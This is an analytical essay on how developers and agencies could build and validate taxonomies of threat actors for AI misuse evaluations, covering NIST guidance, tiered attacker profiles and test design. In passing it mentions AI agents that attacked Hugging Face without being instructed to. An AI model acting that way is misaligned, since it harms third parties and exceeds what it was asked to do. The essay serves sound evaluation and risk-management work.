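There are few past attacks with chemical or biological weapons to classify. A short record is also weak evidence about future attacks. If attacks of some kind happen independently and at a constant rate, 20 years without one is still compatible (at 95% confidence) with an average of one every seven years.

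Industries with long records can be much more exact. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody could defend a figure like that for AI-assisted biological attacks. NIST suggested filling the gap with structured expert judgement, such as the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. This is probably the best method available, but experts who have all studied the same few cases may share blind spots.

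Cyber misuse is hard to fit into a shared taxonomy because the skills and attackers involved vary so widely. NIST noted that a single operation may need anything from a persuasive email to detailed knowledge of network protocols, and that attackers range from "script kiddies" (beginners who run other people's tools) to well-resourced professional groups. Scarce data can't explain the lack of a taxonomy, since many organisations already collect data on attacks and their costs.

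AI incident databases are of limited help in building a shared taxonomy. Many depend on voluntary reports, so according to Ziosi and colleagues they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or most severe ones. A taxonomy built from such data could have several categories for widely reported incidents but omit types of attack that victims don't disclose.

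### Capabilities change faster than categories

NIST expected cyber threats to keep changing as attackers respond to better defences. In biology, AI and biotechnology are both changing, and new risks may come from how models interact with new biotechnology as well as from the models themselves.

Official categories change much more slowly. NIST appears not to have published a new version in the nearly two years since its second draft. In that time, OpenAI announced a model at its "critical" cyber level. Categories can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, one task in NIST's table refers to the 2024 policy on hazardous research that the US government has since decided to revise or replace.

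Rapid progress in AI is a good argument against fixing performance levels in a standard, because they can be out of date within months. The argument doesn't apply to agreeing on how to describe attackers, whose money, time and training will matter for as long as people carry out attacks. The stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, which dates from 2011, also still make sense.

### Governments know the actors and developers know the models

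In its chemical and biological appendix, NIST proposed that developers assess what a model can do and how this affects the barriers attackers face, while government agencies contribute what they know about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios. Agencies could also give developers threat profiles to test against, and might explain what makes an attack likely to succeed and which kinds of actor a capability would help.

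Neither government agencies nor AI developers can build a shared taxonomy alone, because each lacks information the other has. Suppose an agency knows that a violent group has money and premises but has twice failed at the same laboratory step, and a developer knows that its new model is unusually good at helping with that step. Together these facts would justify restricting access to the model, but the developer has never heard of the group and the agency hasn't tested the model. The agency may also be unable to publish what it knows without revealing how it watches the group.

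NIST set up no procedure for this exchange and left the question of how to combine public and private expertise to future work. The proposal also covers only US agencies, so a developer in Paris or Beijing would have to ask a different government, which may worry about different threat actors. Outsiders could not tell whether even two American developers had received the same secret profile. The institute that wrote the draft has no permanent director, so it is not in a good position to organise the exchange.

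Secrecy matters less for cyber misuse, because defenders have already published a lot about attackers.

Threat actors can be hard to imitate even when evaluators know who they are. NIST warned in both drafts that evaluators may lack a real attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that a realistic imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical.

### Detailed profiles could help attackers

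NIST's two pieces of advice to developers about threat profiles are hard to reconcile. In the main text of the second draft, it recommended sharing information about the profiles with other organisations and the public, to build joint knowledge and save resources. In the chemical and biological appendix, it listed detailed profiles among the things that may be suitable only for a limited group. NIST acknowledged the trade-off in a footnote and left developers to judge each case.

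Publishing information other than technical instructions can also be dangerous. A profile concluding that a lone graduate could succeed might make someone more willing to try, even if it contained no science. NIST also warned that someone could combine several pieces of information to cause harm.

MIRI suggested that documentation be public by default, but checked for anything dangerous before release. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommended that developers write several versions of their safety arguments for different audiences, since a complete version might contain detailed threat profiles.

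However, NIST's list of information that may be useful to publish includes the general framework for creating profiles, high-level categories of threat actor and the dimensions used to assess capability. These make up most of a taxonomy, so the risk of informing attackers doesn't explain why there is no shared one. It does explain why outsiders would struggle to check a taxonomy, since they could see the categories but not the detailed cases behind them.

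### What commenters asked NIST to change

Commenters on the first draft asked NIST for opposing changes. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) argued that developers need more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted NIST to recognise the limits of measuring misuse risk. SIIA suggested calling a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

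The GovAI researchers estimated that at least 180 publicly released models already had tens of billions of parameters, and thought few if any posed serious risks. Whether a model counted as dual-use therefore depended almost entirely on the phrase "high levels of performance", which nobody had defined. They took a middle position, advising NIST to name some clear inclusions and exclusions but leave some ambiguity, because experts were unsure which models were dangerous.

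The researchers also complained that NIST used terms inconsistently. It used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" apparently as synonyms, without defining either, and mixed "capabilities of concern" with "dangerous capabilities". The researchers preferred "dangerous capabilities" because it was more common elsewhere. In 2025 NIST used that term in a few places but did not define it.

The GovAI researchers considered risk estimates too unreliable for deciding whether a developer should release a model. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, but admitted that there was no best practice for setting those. MIRI wanted numerical limits, such as a promise not to deploy a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. It wanted independent experts to at least review these limits, and ideally to set or approve them. But MIRI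 acknowledged that there was no good method for telling whether a model had crossed such a limit, and doubted more generally that threat modelling was certain enough to guide action.

The table compares the main requests with the second draft. NIST did not say which comments led to which changes, so a match does not prove influence. (The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, as AI Alliance puts it on its website.)

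| Request | Made by | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bias, discrimination and hallucination | CDT and Data & Society | No, though NIST no longer names them as exclusions |
| Define thresholds and add capability thresholds | GovAI researchers | No. NIST removed risk thresholds and defined no replacement |
| Use numerical limits that outsiders review or set | MIRI | No. Developers follow their own risk tolerance |
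| Be more specific about threat profiles | RAND, MIRI | Yes. The glossary lists four parts |
| Check profiles and forecasts against evidence | GovAI researchers, MIRI | Mostly. NIST recommends real data and comparing past predictions with actual effects |
| Adapt the guidance to open models | GovAI researchers, Center for Data Innovation | Yes, according to NIST |
| Admit what developers cannot yet do | SIIA, MIRI | Partly. A footnote says some objectives may be hard to achieve fully |

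NIST was more willing to specify what a profile should contain than which risks are unacceptable. That is understandable for a voluntary guideline, but it left developers to make the most contentious decisions themselves.

The dispute over scope shows how a category can be defined inconsistently. In 2024 NIST excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination by name. CDT and Data & Society replied that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or spread falsehoods, and cited Russia's use of social media to exploit social divisions before the 2016 US election. This objection seems right, at least for deliberate acts. NIST defined misuse by intention but excluded these harms by topic, so it was unclear whether a deliberate campaign of discrimination counted as misuse. NIST made the text more consistent in 2025 by removing the named exclusions. But it also removed deception from its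 introductory examples of misuse, so the draft may give developers even less reason to consider such campaigns.

### Missing science or missing coordination?

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and poor implementation of what people already agree on.

A developer would mostly use a misuse taxonomy when planning risk management and identifying risks. The review lists 15 open problems for these two stages. It attributes eight to a poor fit with established methods, six to poor implementation and only one to a lack of consensus. The problem that lacks consensus is how to judge whether safeguards work when they have hardly any record of real use.

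Judging by the count, better science would not be enough, but the count probably understates how much science is missing. One of the eight problems of fit, how to identify events that have never happened, is at least partly scientific. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers do not yet understand it well enough to describe them.

The causes in this section similarly divide into limits on evidence and problems of coordination. Even if every developer and government cooperated fully, biological attacks would still be rare and test results would still carry over poorly from one task to another. OpenAI calls a biology graduate a "novice", while Microsoft calls one "medium-skilled". No experiment could settle which term is right, but the two companies could quickly agree on one. The unshared profiles and undefined thresholds are mainly coordination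 problems too, although deciding where a threshold should lie also requires evidence.

### Would a common scheme do more harm than good?

One worry is that standardising would freeze immature ideas. A scheme from 2024 might have given a lot of space to whether an attacker could train or customise a model. Companies might then have kept filling in those categories after they stopped mattering much, because auditors expected it.

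A common scheme could also hide unusual threats. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that found risk taxonomies reduce blind spots and help people understand each other, but can look misleadingly complete when there is little data behind them. CDT and Data & Society warned of a similar effect in red teams, where specialists in complex cyberattacks might neglect simple phishing. Evaluators who shared an official checklist could all make the same mistake.

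Organisations can agree on a form for stating their assumptions without agreeing on the threats. Clinical trial registries, for example, require researchers to state who could take part and what they measured, but not to agree beforehand on which drug works. NIST's definition of a threat profile is already a simple form of this kind, because it names four things to describe and lets the developer decide what to write. If one company wrote "biology graduate, alone, $5,000" and another wrote "ten people with PhDs, $2 million", readers would at least know that they had assessed different dangers.

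This largely addresses the worry about freezing ideas, since companies could change their entries whenever they learned something. It does less to address the worry about unusual threats, because somebody still has to choose the fields. A form that required a threat actor would have had no sensible entry for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and one that listed only CBRN and cyber harms would have left out bombings.

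A common form also falls short of a taxonomy because it has no rule for grouping cases. That is arguably an advantage for now, because researchers could compare a few years of completed forms and see which distinctions changed evaluation results before anyone made those distinctions official. The form would need an open field for threats that fit nowhere else, and someone would have to read the entries.

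## How could an organisation build its own taxonomy?

Without a common scheme, an organisation that wants to plan and compare misuse tests has to build its own or adapt an existing one. The ten steps below combine a general method for building taxonomies with advice on AI misuse. Each step should produce a written record so that people can trace a mistake to its source.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
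| 1. State the purpose | One sentence naming the users and the decision they have to make |
| 2. Collect cases and existing schemes | A list of actors and incidents to classify |
| 3. Choose attributes | A short list of ways in which actors differ |
| 4. Define tiers | For each tier, a fact that someone could check |
| 5. List the tasks on the way to harm | A chain of tasks for each kind of harm |
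| 6. Mark the bottleneck for each actor | The task at which that actor would most likely fail |
| 7. Name the capability that would remove it | A model ability specific enough to test |
| 8. Choose a few profiles | A handful of actors, with a reason for each |
| 9. Fix the test settings | A dated plan, written before the tests |
| 10. Set triggers for revision | A list of events that reopen earlier steps |

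The first four steps produce categories of threat actor, and the next three produce capabilities of concern. Each capability comes from a particular actor's bottleneck, so every capability corresponds to a category of actor.

### Purpose, cases and attributes

The early steps follow the method that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) describe in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business, and judged that nearly a third relied on intuition alone. Their method is meant to replace intuition with a procedure.

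They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two options, in which every object has exactly one option on each dimension. The STIX threat actor types would not qualify as a dimension because they overlap.

The builder begins with a "meta-characteristic", a broad feature from which all the dimensions must follow. Someone who classifies computers by processing power will look at processor speed and memory, while someone who classifies them by how people use them will look at the interface. The meta-characteristic depends on the taxonomy's purpose. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) expanded the method to 18 steps, the first three of which specify the phenomenon, the users and the purpose. A company about to release an open-weight model might write: "Our evaluation team will use this to decide which misuse tests to run and whom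 to recruit for them."

Zhang used the Nickerson method to build a taxonomy of threat actors. The meta-characteristic, which determines what attributes the taxonomy can include, was the capacities that would help adversaries use AI systems to cause harm. The taxonomy leaves out motive because it is not a capacity. That is reasonable for designing tests, because evaluators can recruit people with particular training but can't recruit people for their malice. A police force that wanted to know who is likely to attack would need a different meta-characteristic.

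#### Starting from cases or from concepts

An organisation can find the dimensions of its taxonomy by starting from cases or from concepts. To start from cases, it takes a sample, notes how the members differ and groups these differences into dimensions. To start from concepts, it proposes dimensions based on theory or experience, then checks whether real cases fit them. Nickerson and colleagues recommend starting from cases if there is plenty of data but little understanding, and from concepts if there is little data but good understanding. An organisation that has neither should study the subject further before classifying anything.

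By this rule, a taxonomy of cyber attackers could start from cases, because defenders have recorded many. A taxonomy of biological attackers would have to start from concepts, because few cases are on record. Kundisch and colleagues recommend using each approach at least once. Even a few biological cases might show that a dimension that looks sensible doesn't distinguish between them.

Nickerson and colleagues tried their method on mobile phone applications. They derived two dimensions from voice calls, messaging and television: whether the user and the application interact in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. They then added five applications, such as navigation and advertising, to see whether two dimensions were enough. They also advise dropping any feature that nearly all the objects share. Nearly all threat actors have internet access, for instance, so that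 feature would hardly help to distinguish them.

#### When to stop

The builder repeats the process until the taxonomy meets eight objective and five subjective conditions. In summary, the objective conditions are that the builder has examined all the objects or a representative sample, the last round changed nothing, nothing appears twice, and no category is empty. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, separates objects that differ in interesting ways, covers the whole field, has room for additions and helps to explain the objects. Nickerson and colleagues suggest between five and nine dimensions for conciseness.

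The rule against empty categories is hard to apply to misuse, because a developer needs categories for attackers who have not yet acted. Zhang therefore accepts a tier if at least one *plausible* actor would belong in it. This change seems necessary, but it makes the rule easy to satisfy, since almost anyone can imagine an actor for any tier.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang drew the attributes from RAND's operational capacity levels, a RAND report on biological AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four.

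| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: prompts models through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Expert: changes a model's weights directly | Pioneer: does what others thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: has no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out work and solves problems independently | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
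| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person or a cluster of two to four doing everything | Group: about 4 to 12 people with informal leadership | Specialised: 12 to 30 people with defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100 people under central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, with formal ways of preserving knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: purpose-built and under the actor's own control | Extensive: large facilities, sustained over time | None |
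| Financial capacity (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 24 hours to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models. A hacker's knowledge of networks counts as domain knowledge, like a biologist's knowledge of microbes. Infrastructure covers what the actor already has, and anything they could still buy falls under financial capacity.

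The hypothetical biologist from earlier fits this scheme better than he fits most of the others. He is S1, C1 and F2, with a time horizon of T4 or T5. His degree and two years of routine laboratory work put him at P2 or P3, depending on whether he could plan an approach himself. His infrastructure is I2 if he still has access to a laboratory and I1 if he doesn't. The original description omitted this detail, although it could easily determine whether he succeeds.

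#### Two example profiles

Zhang gives two complete profiles. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher, rated S2, P3, C1, I2, F1 and T4. This person has graduate training in microbiology and access to a shared university laboratory, and has been working alone towards an attack for several months. They have little money and little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots.

The second is a small criminal group, rated S3, P2, C2, I3, F3 and T2. Its five members want quick profit and have an informal leader. They rent their infrastructure, use attack tools that anyone can buy, and know little about any particular target.

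Some of these ratings do not match the descriptions. Someone who has barely gone beyond consumer chatbots should be rated S1, because S2 requires running one's own copy of a model. Zhang describes the criminals' skill with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of S2, but rates it S3. Zhang also rates their infrastructure I3, which is for infrastructure under an actor's own control, although the criminals rent theirs and the provider could cut them off.

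These mismatches could lead to the wrong tests. An S2 researcher can run an open-weight model on a private computer where nobody can monitor it, whereas an S1 researcher depends on services that other people run. An organisation could avoid this problem by attaching a checkable question to every tier, such as "Has this person run a model on their own hardware?" or "Could somebody else withdraw this equipment?" The term "intuitive mastery" badly needs such a question, although the tiers for money and time hardly do.

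### Tasks, bottlenecks and capabilities

The attributes describe only what an actor has, so the organisation also lists the tasks an actor must complete to cause each harm, as NIST's definition of a threat profile requires.

It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, suggests splitting tasks until an expert could estimate each one's chance of success, and leaving out tasks that are helpful but not essential. Small tasks are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But a very detailed list takes more work and is more likely to miss some routes an attacker could take. Experts may also imagine different methods for each small task, so that their combined estimates describe an attack nobody would carry out.

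The next step is to find each actor's bottleneck. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study on cyberattacks, saved effort by not asking experts how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even if AI made such a step certain to succeed, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18. Another possible rule, which Murray and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Rodriguez and colleagues, is to call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

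The table applies this step to Zhang's two actors. The bottlenecks follow Zhang's reading of the profiles.

| | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Already has | Relevant training, a laboratory and several months | Money, attack tools and skill with AI |
| Likely bottleneck | Organising a long project alone with very little money | Learning enough about a particular target |
| Capability that would remove it | Planning a project of many steps within tight limits, and revising the plan when something fails | Quickly gathering and interpreting information about an organisation's systems |
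| Capability that would add little | Explaining the basics of microbiology | Teaching people how to build tools around AI models |

These are guesses, and an organisation should compare them with any similar case on record. For example, the attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls got stuck on unexpected technical problems, not on a lack of information about targets. If the criminal group resembles that attacker, the capability to test is troubleshooting.

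Sometimes no model ability would remove the bottleneck, because the actor lacks a controlled material or a place to work. The output of the seventh step is then "none", and the organisation can spend its testing budget on other actors until something changes.

### Choosing a few profiles out of 12,500

Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500 combinations. At one evaluation a week, testing them all would take about 240 years. Many combinations are absurd, such as an institution of several hundred people with less than $1,000. But even if only 1% were plausible, the remaining 125 would be far too many for trials with human participants.

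Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of the actors, targets and types of attack in existing lists. They reduced these to nine by preferring attacks that have been common, removing unrealistic ones, keeping only those where AI should make some difference, and dropping near-duplicates.

The first rule favours attackers who are already active over newcomers. Murray and colleagues partly made up for this by including some novel elements. An organisation could also reserve one profile for a newcomer.

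Another useful idea from the cyber study is to choose scenarios in pairs. Two of its scenarios involve the same level of attacker and the same kind of ransomware attack, but the target is a small company in one and a large company in the other. Comparing them indicates whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger victims. A developer could pair actors in the same way, for instance by testing the graduate researcher and someone who differs only in having no training (P1 instead of P3). If the model helps one much more than the other, the developer learns that training matters. If the actors differed in several ways, it would be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

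Zhang also allows ranges, such as T1 to T3 for anyone who takes up to a month. One profile can then represent a whole population of actors, but the evaluators must choose a time limit for their test and should state which end of the range they chose.

The organisation should record the profiles it left out as untested. Readers may otherwise assume that it considered them and found them safe.

### Turning a profile into test settings

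Zhang's two actors require very different evaluations. The participants and tasks below are largely Zhang's suggestions, and the times and AI budgets follow from the tiers.

| Setting | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with real expertise in the field, such as PhDs or postdoctoral researchers, working alone | Small teams that are good with AI but know little about the target |
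| Tasks | Planning a long, harmless project with an AI agent's help | Researching a mock company and its systems |
| Time | One to six months, or a shorter test that allows for the difference | Up to a week, in several connected sessions |
| Elicitation | Ordinary prompting, or a self-run model if S2 is right | Workflows that combine models with other tools |
| AI budget | Under $1,000 | A share of $50,000 to $1 million |

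The difference in budget alone could change the result. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the researcher could afford fewer than 100 attempts, while the criminal group could afford 5,000 even with the smallest budget in its tier.

PhDs and postdoctoral researchers may be too experienced to stand in for the researcher, whose profile is P3. Many of them can carry out work and solve problems independently, which is the definition of P4. Graduate students would probably be a closer match.

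Zhang adds three suggestions that would apply to most profiles:

- Give participants the results of any steps the actor could complete unaided. Otherwise, a failure at one of those steps could hide how much the model helps later on.
- Allow time to get used to the test environment, since a real attacker would already know their own equipment.
- Explain how the tools and equipment in the test correspond to a tier of infrastructure.

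Few evaluators can spend six months on one trial. NIST suggests compensating by giving testers more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. In the graduate researcher's case, dividing the task would be a mistake, because the evaluators would then be doing the planning that the test is supposed to measure. A shorter project with as many interdependent decisions is a better option.

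#### Why fix the settings in advance?

Zhang proposes that companies publish which threat actors they are worried about before they see a trial's results. Otherwise, a company whose model helped graduate students a great deal could decide afterwards that it was only worried about complete beginners. Medical researchers and economists publish their analysis plans in advance to guard against the same problem.

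The plan should state the actor's six tiers, the participants, the tasks, the time limit, the number of attempts, the budget and the comparison group. It should also state which result would lead to stronger safeguards, because otherwise the company could keep the actor fixed and move the threshold instead.

Zhang proposes that developers describe threat actors in their safety frameworks and report, in the document accompanying each model, how its tests matched those actors. An outside body would check both and enter the profiles and results in a public register, leaving out anything dangerous. Nobody appears to run such a register yet, but a company can start by dating its own plans and publishing them with the results.

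### When to revise

A fixed yearly review could easily come too late. Zhang ties reviews to events instead: outsiders would check the profiles whenever a company changes them, and the tests whenever it releases a frontier model. Other events should also reopen the taxonomy:

- Someone misuses a model in a way that fits none of the profiles. The organisation should return to its cases and attributes.
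- A new model removes a bottleneck, so the organisation has to look for the next one.
- A tier stops separating people. For example, S3 requires someone to build workflows around a model, but a good AI agent may now do that for a person with S1 skills.
- Prices fall enough for an actor to afford something that was previously out of reach.

Kundisch and colleagues marked four points where a builder can re-enter their process, so a revision doesn't have to start from the beginning. A change in prices might affect only a few profiles, while a new purpose could require different attributes.

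An open-weight developer, which cannot withdraw a model, should go through this list before a release and plan for any change that seems likely.

### Three alternatives to a taxonomy of attributes

#### Named personas

The simplest alternative is to describe a few imagined attackers in ordinary language, as Magic did when it described a computer science undergraduate. These personas are quick to write and easy to remember.

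The main weakness of a persona is that its writer may leave out details that did not seem important. Magic specified its student's education, time and computing budget, but the phrases in Zhang's survey do not cover whether the student works alone or has any special access. Writing a line for each of the six attributes fixes this with little effort. It also turns the persona into a profile, which the organisation can write without building a taxonomy first.

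#### Schemes built on attack steps

An organisation could instead classify the steps of an attack and ask which ones a model can perform. For cyberattacks, MITRE ATT&CK divides attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues chose it over the seven-stage Kill Chain because its larger set of tactics can describe both simple attacks and complex state operations. They rejected detailed diagrams of attacks on a single network because data on individual networks is scarce and AI would help more with attacks on some networks than on others.

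This approach suits cyber evaluators and defenders, who need to know which step to test or protect. It is less useful for deciding who should take part in a trial. It also requires a specialist to choose the relevant steps, because attackers do not use every tactic or follow a fixed order.

#### Quantitative risk models

SaferAI's method is the most ambitious of the three. For each scenario, researchers estimate:

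expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The last term is missing from the product implied by NIST's account of automation, attainment and accessibility. Murray and colleagues first estimated these quantities for a world with little or no use of AI. Experts then used a version of the Delphi method to estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a range as well as a best guess. A computer drew many random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

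Numerical predictions make mistakes easier to discover. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, whoever built it has to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant uplift" is much harder to refute.

This takes a lot of time and effort, however. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to provide up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. The researchers say such a process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model to play five different experts.

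This substitute was only partly successful. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

The results also show how small errors can accumulate. The AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios but reduced it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the language model predicting that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to it giving ranges that were too narrow. If each of four factors is 10% too low, their product is 34% too low.

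The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The comparison with "current" AI is also more than a year old. For now, the method is more useful for exposing assumptions than for setting a dollar limit.

#### Costs and likely users

Only the cost of the quantitative model in this table comes from a published project. The others are rough guesses.

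| Approach | Main cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Named personas | A few days, with advice from someone who knows the field | Small developers and deployers |
| Attack steps | A specialist's time to adapt a free catalogue | Cyber evaluators and defenders |
| Attributes and tiers | Several weeks of staff time, plus the tests | Developers that run trials with people |
| Quantitative model | Weeks or months of several experts' time for each scenario | Regulators, research institutes and the largest developers |

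An organisation can combine these approaches. The ten steps already use attributes to describe actors and use attack steps to find bottlenecks. A large developer could add a quantitative model for the one or two scenarios that worry it most.

### What if an organisation cannot run trials?

A small developer or a deployer (a company that builds another company's model into its own product) may have no laboratory and no budget for recruiting participants. It can still write two or three personas, fill in the six attributes for each and list the tasks its product could help with. That might take three or four pages.

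NIST advises deployers to start with information from the model's original developer. The most useful question is which actor the developer had in mind. If the developer tested the model with graduate students and the deployer is worried about similar people, the result may apply to the deployer's case. If the developer cannot describe the actor, the deployer should not rely on a statement that the model is safe.

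The deployer must then consider what its own product changes. Suppose a company connects a general-purpose model to software that designs experiments and operates laboratory instruments. A customer previously at I1 can now use equipment that used to require institutional access, and the model may be able to complete tasks it could only describe before. The original developer's tests do not cover that combination.

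For such changes, NIST recommends starting with automated or other inexpensive tests. If the model clearly fails at the relevant tasks even with good elicitation, the deployer may not need further tests. If the result is unclear or worrying, the deployer needs a more precise test. A deployer that cannot pay for one can limit the feature to verified customers or leave it out.

Deployers can also see who signs up and what those customers try to do, which a trial cannot show. If a product intended for schools receives requests that only a trained chemist would make, its personas are wrong, and the company can correct them without running an experiment.

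## How could a taxonomy be validated?

Four tests would help an organisation find out whether the categories in its taxonomy of threat actors work.

| Test | Question | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do different people classify the same actor alike? | Two evaluators read one description and choose different tiers |
| Coverage | Do real cases fit? | Known attackers fit no tier or several, or nearly all of them fall into one |
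| Discrimination | Do different tiers give different evaluation results? | A model helps people in two neighbouring tiers equally |
| Prediction | Does the scheme anticipate later misuse? | Most new cases match profiles that the organisation chose not to test |

A taxonomy can pass one test and fail the others. For example, sorting attackers by the first letter of their surname would be almost perfectly reliable but useless for designing an evaluation. It still makes sense to test reliability first, because a result for "P3 actors" means little if evaluators disagree about which actors are P3.

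### A worked example of reliability

Suppose two evaluators read 20 short descriptions of actors and independently assign each actor a tier for prior domain knowledge. They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%.

Some of that agreement is luck. If both evaluators put most people in P2, they would often match without reading the descriptions at all. Suppose luck alone would produce 30% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the evaluators achieved:

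kappa = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale, which *SoK* (2026) applies to a taxonomy of cyber incident response, 0.57 counts as "moderate". The tier definitions evidently help the evaluators agree more often than they would by chance, but the evaluators would still recruit different participants for six of the 20 actors.

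The figure is also very uncertain because it rests on only twenty descriptions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.86, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". A sample this small can't show that a definition is good, though it can reveal a bad one.

Kappa also depends on the mix of actors. If nearly all 20 were complete novices, chance agreement might be 60%, and the same 14 matches would give a kappa of only 0.25.

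Even a high kappa would not show that the evaluators were right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistakes. It would also measure agreement on only one of the six attributes. If the evaluators agreed on each attribute 70% of the time, independently of the other attributes, their full profiles would match only about 12% of the time (0.7^6).

The six disagreements are probably more useful than the kappa. If most of them involve people like the hypothetical biologist, who could be P2 or P3, the organisation knows to rewrite the boundary between those two categories.

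### How well do experts agree in other fields?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a well-established scheme in software security, performs surprisingly badly. It rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on the answers to eight questions about the flaw. Many companies use the scores to decide what to fix first.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. For one common website flaw, 58% gave the official answer, that an attack requires some action by a victim, and the rest said it doesn't. Users also split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, and they did so for all five flaws the researchers examined.

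When 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity level than they had the first time. About 43% of the individual ratings changed. These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose questions that experts had called difficult, though the flaws themselves were common.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, yet about 30% of the participants had never read it. The guidance on hard cases was spread over three documents. An organisation with its own taxonomy could print each tier's rule on the rating form, next to a borderline example, so that raters don't have to look for the guidance elsewhere.

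Another participant adjusted the answers until the final score seemed right. An evaluator could easily do the same with a threat actor, for instance by choosing P2 because P3 would require an expensive trial. Raters should therefore assign tiers before they know which profiles the organisation will test.

The study also shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Two questions about how an attacker reaches a flaw divided the participants in similar proportions, but agreement was 0.75 for one and 0.33 for the other. The two popular answers to the first question were adjacent on the scale, so the disagreement counted as small. This is sensible for ordered tiers, because confusing P2 with P3 matters less than confusing P1 with P5. Ordinary kappa counts both mistakes equally, so a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would suit a taxonomy of tiers better.

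Another problem is that raters may choose different things to rate, as agencies do when they rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Zhang cites a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, who compared six agencies' ESG ratings and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in what the agencies chose to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. The researchers had to build a common taxonomy afterwards to compare the ratings.

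Zhang uses this to argue for a shared list of attributes, and the argument is a good one. But 62% of the divergence had other causes, such as measuring the same thing in different ways, so two AI companies that both used Zhang's six attributes could still disagree about which tier a biology graduate belongs in.

### Have researchers tested AI taxonomies?

Researchers have run reliability tests on several taxonomies of AI incidents, but apparently on none that sorts potential misusers into tiers.

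The most useful precedent is *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the failures using a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 failures each. The researchers labelled 31 of the failures again to check agreement, and kappa was 0.89 (interval 0.75 to 1.00). The categories were four kinds of technical failure, which are probably easier to tell apart than threat actors' levels of expertise.

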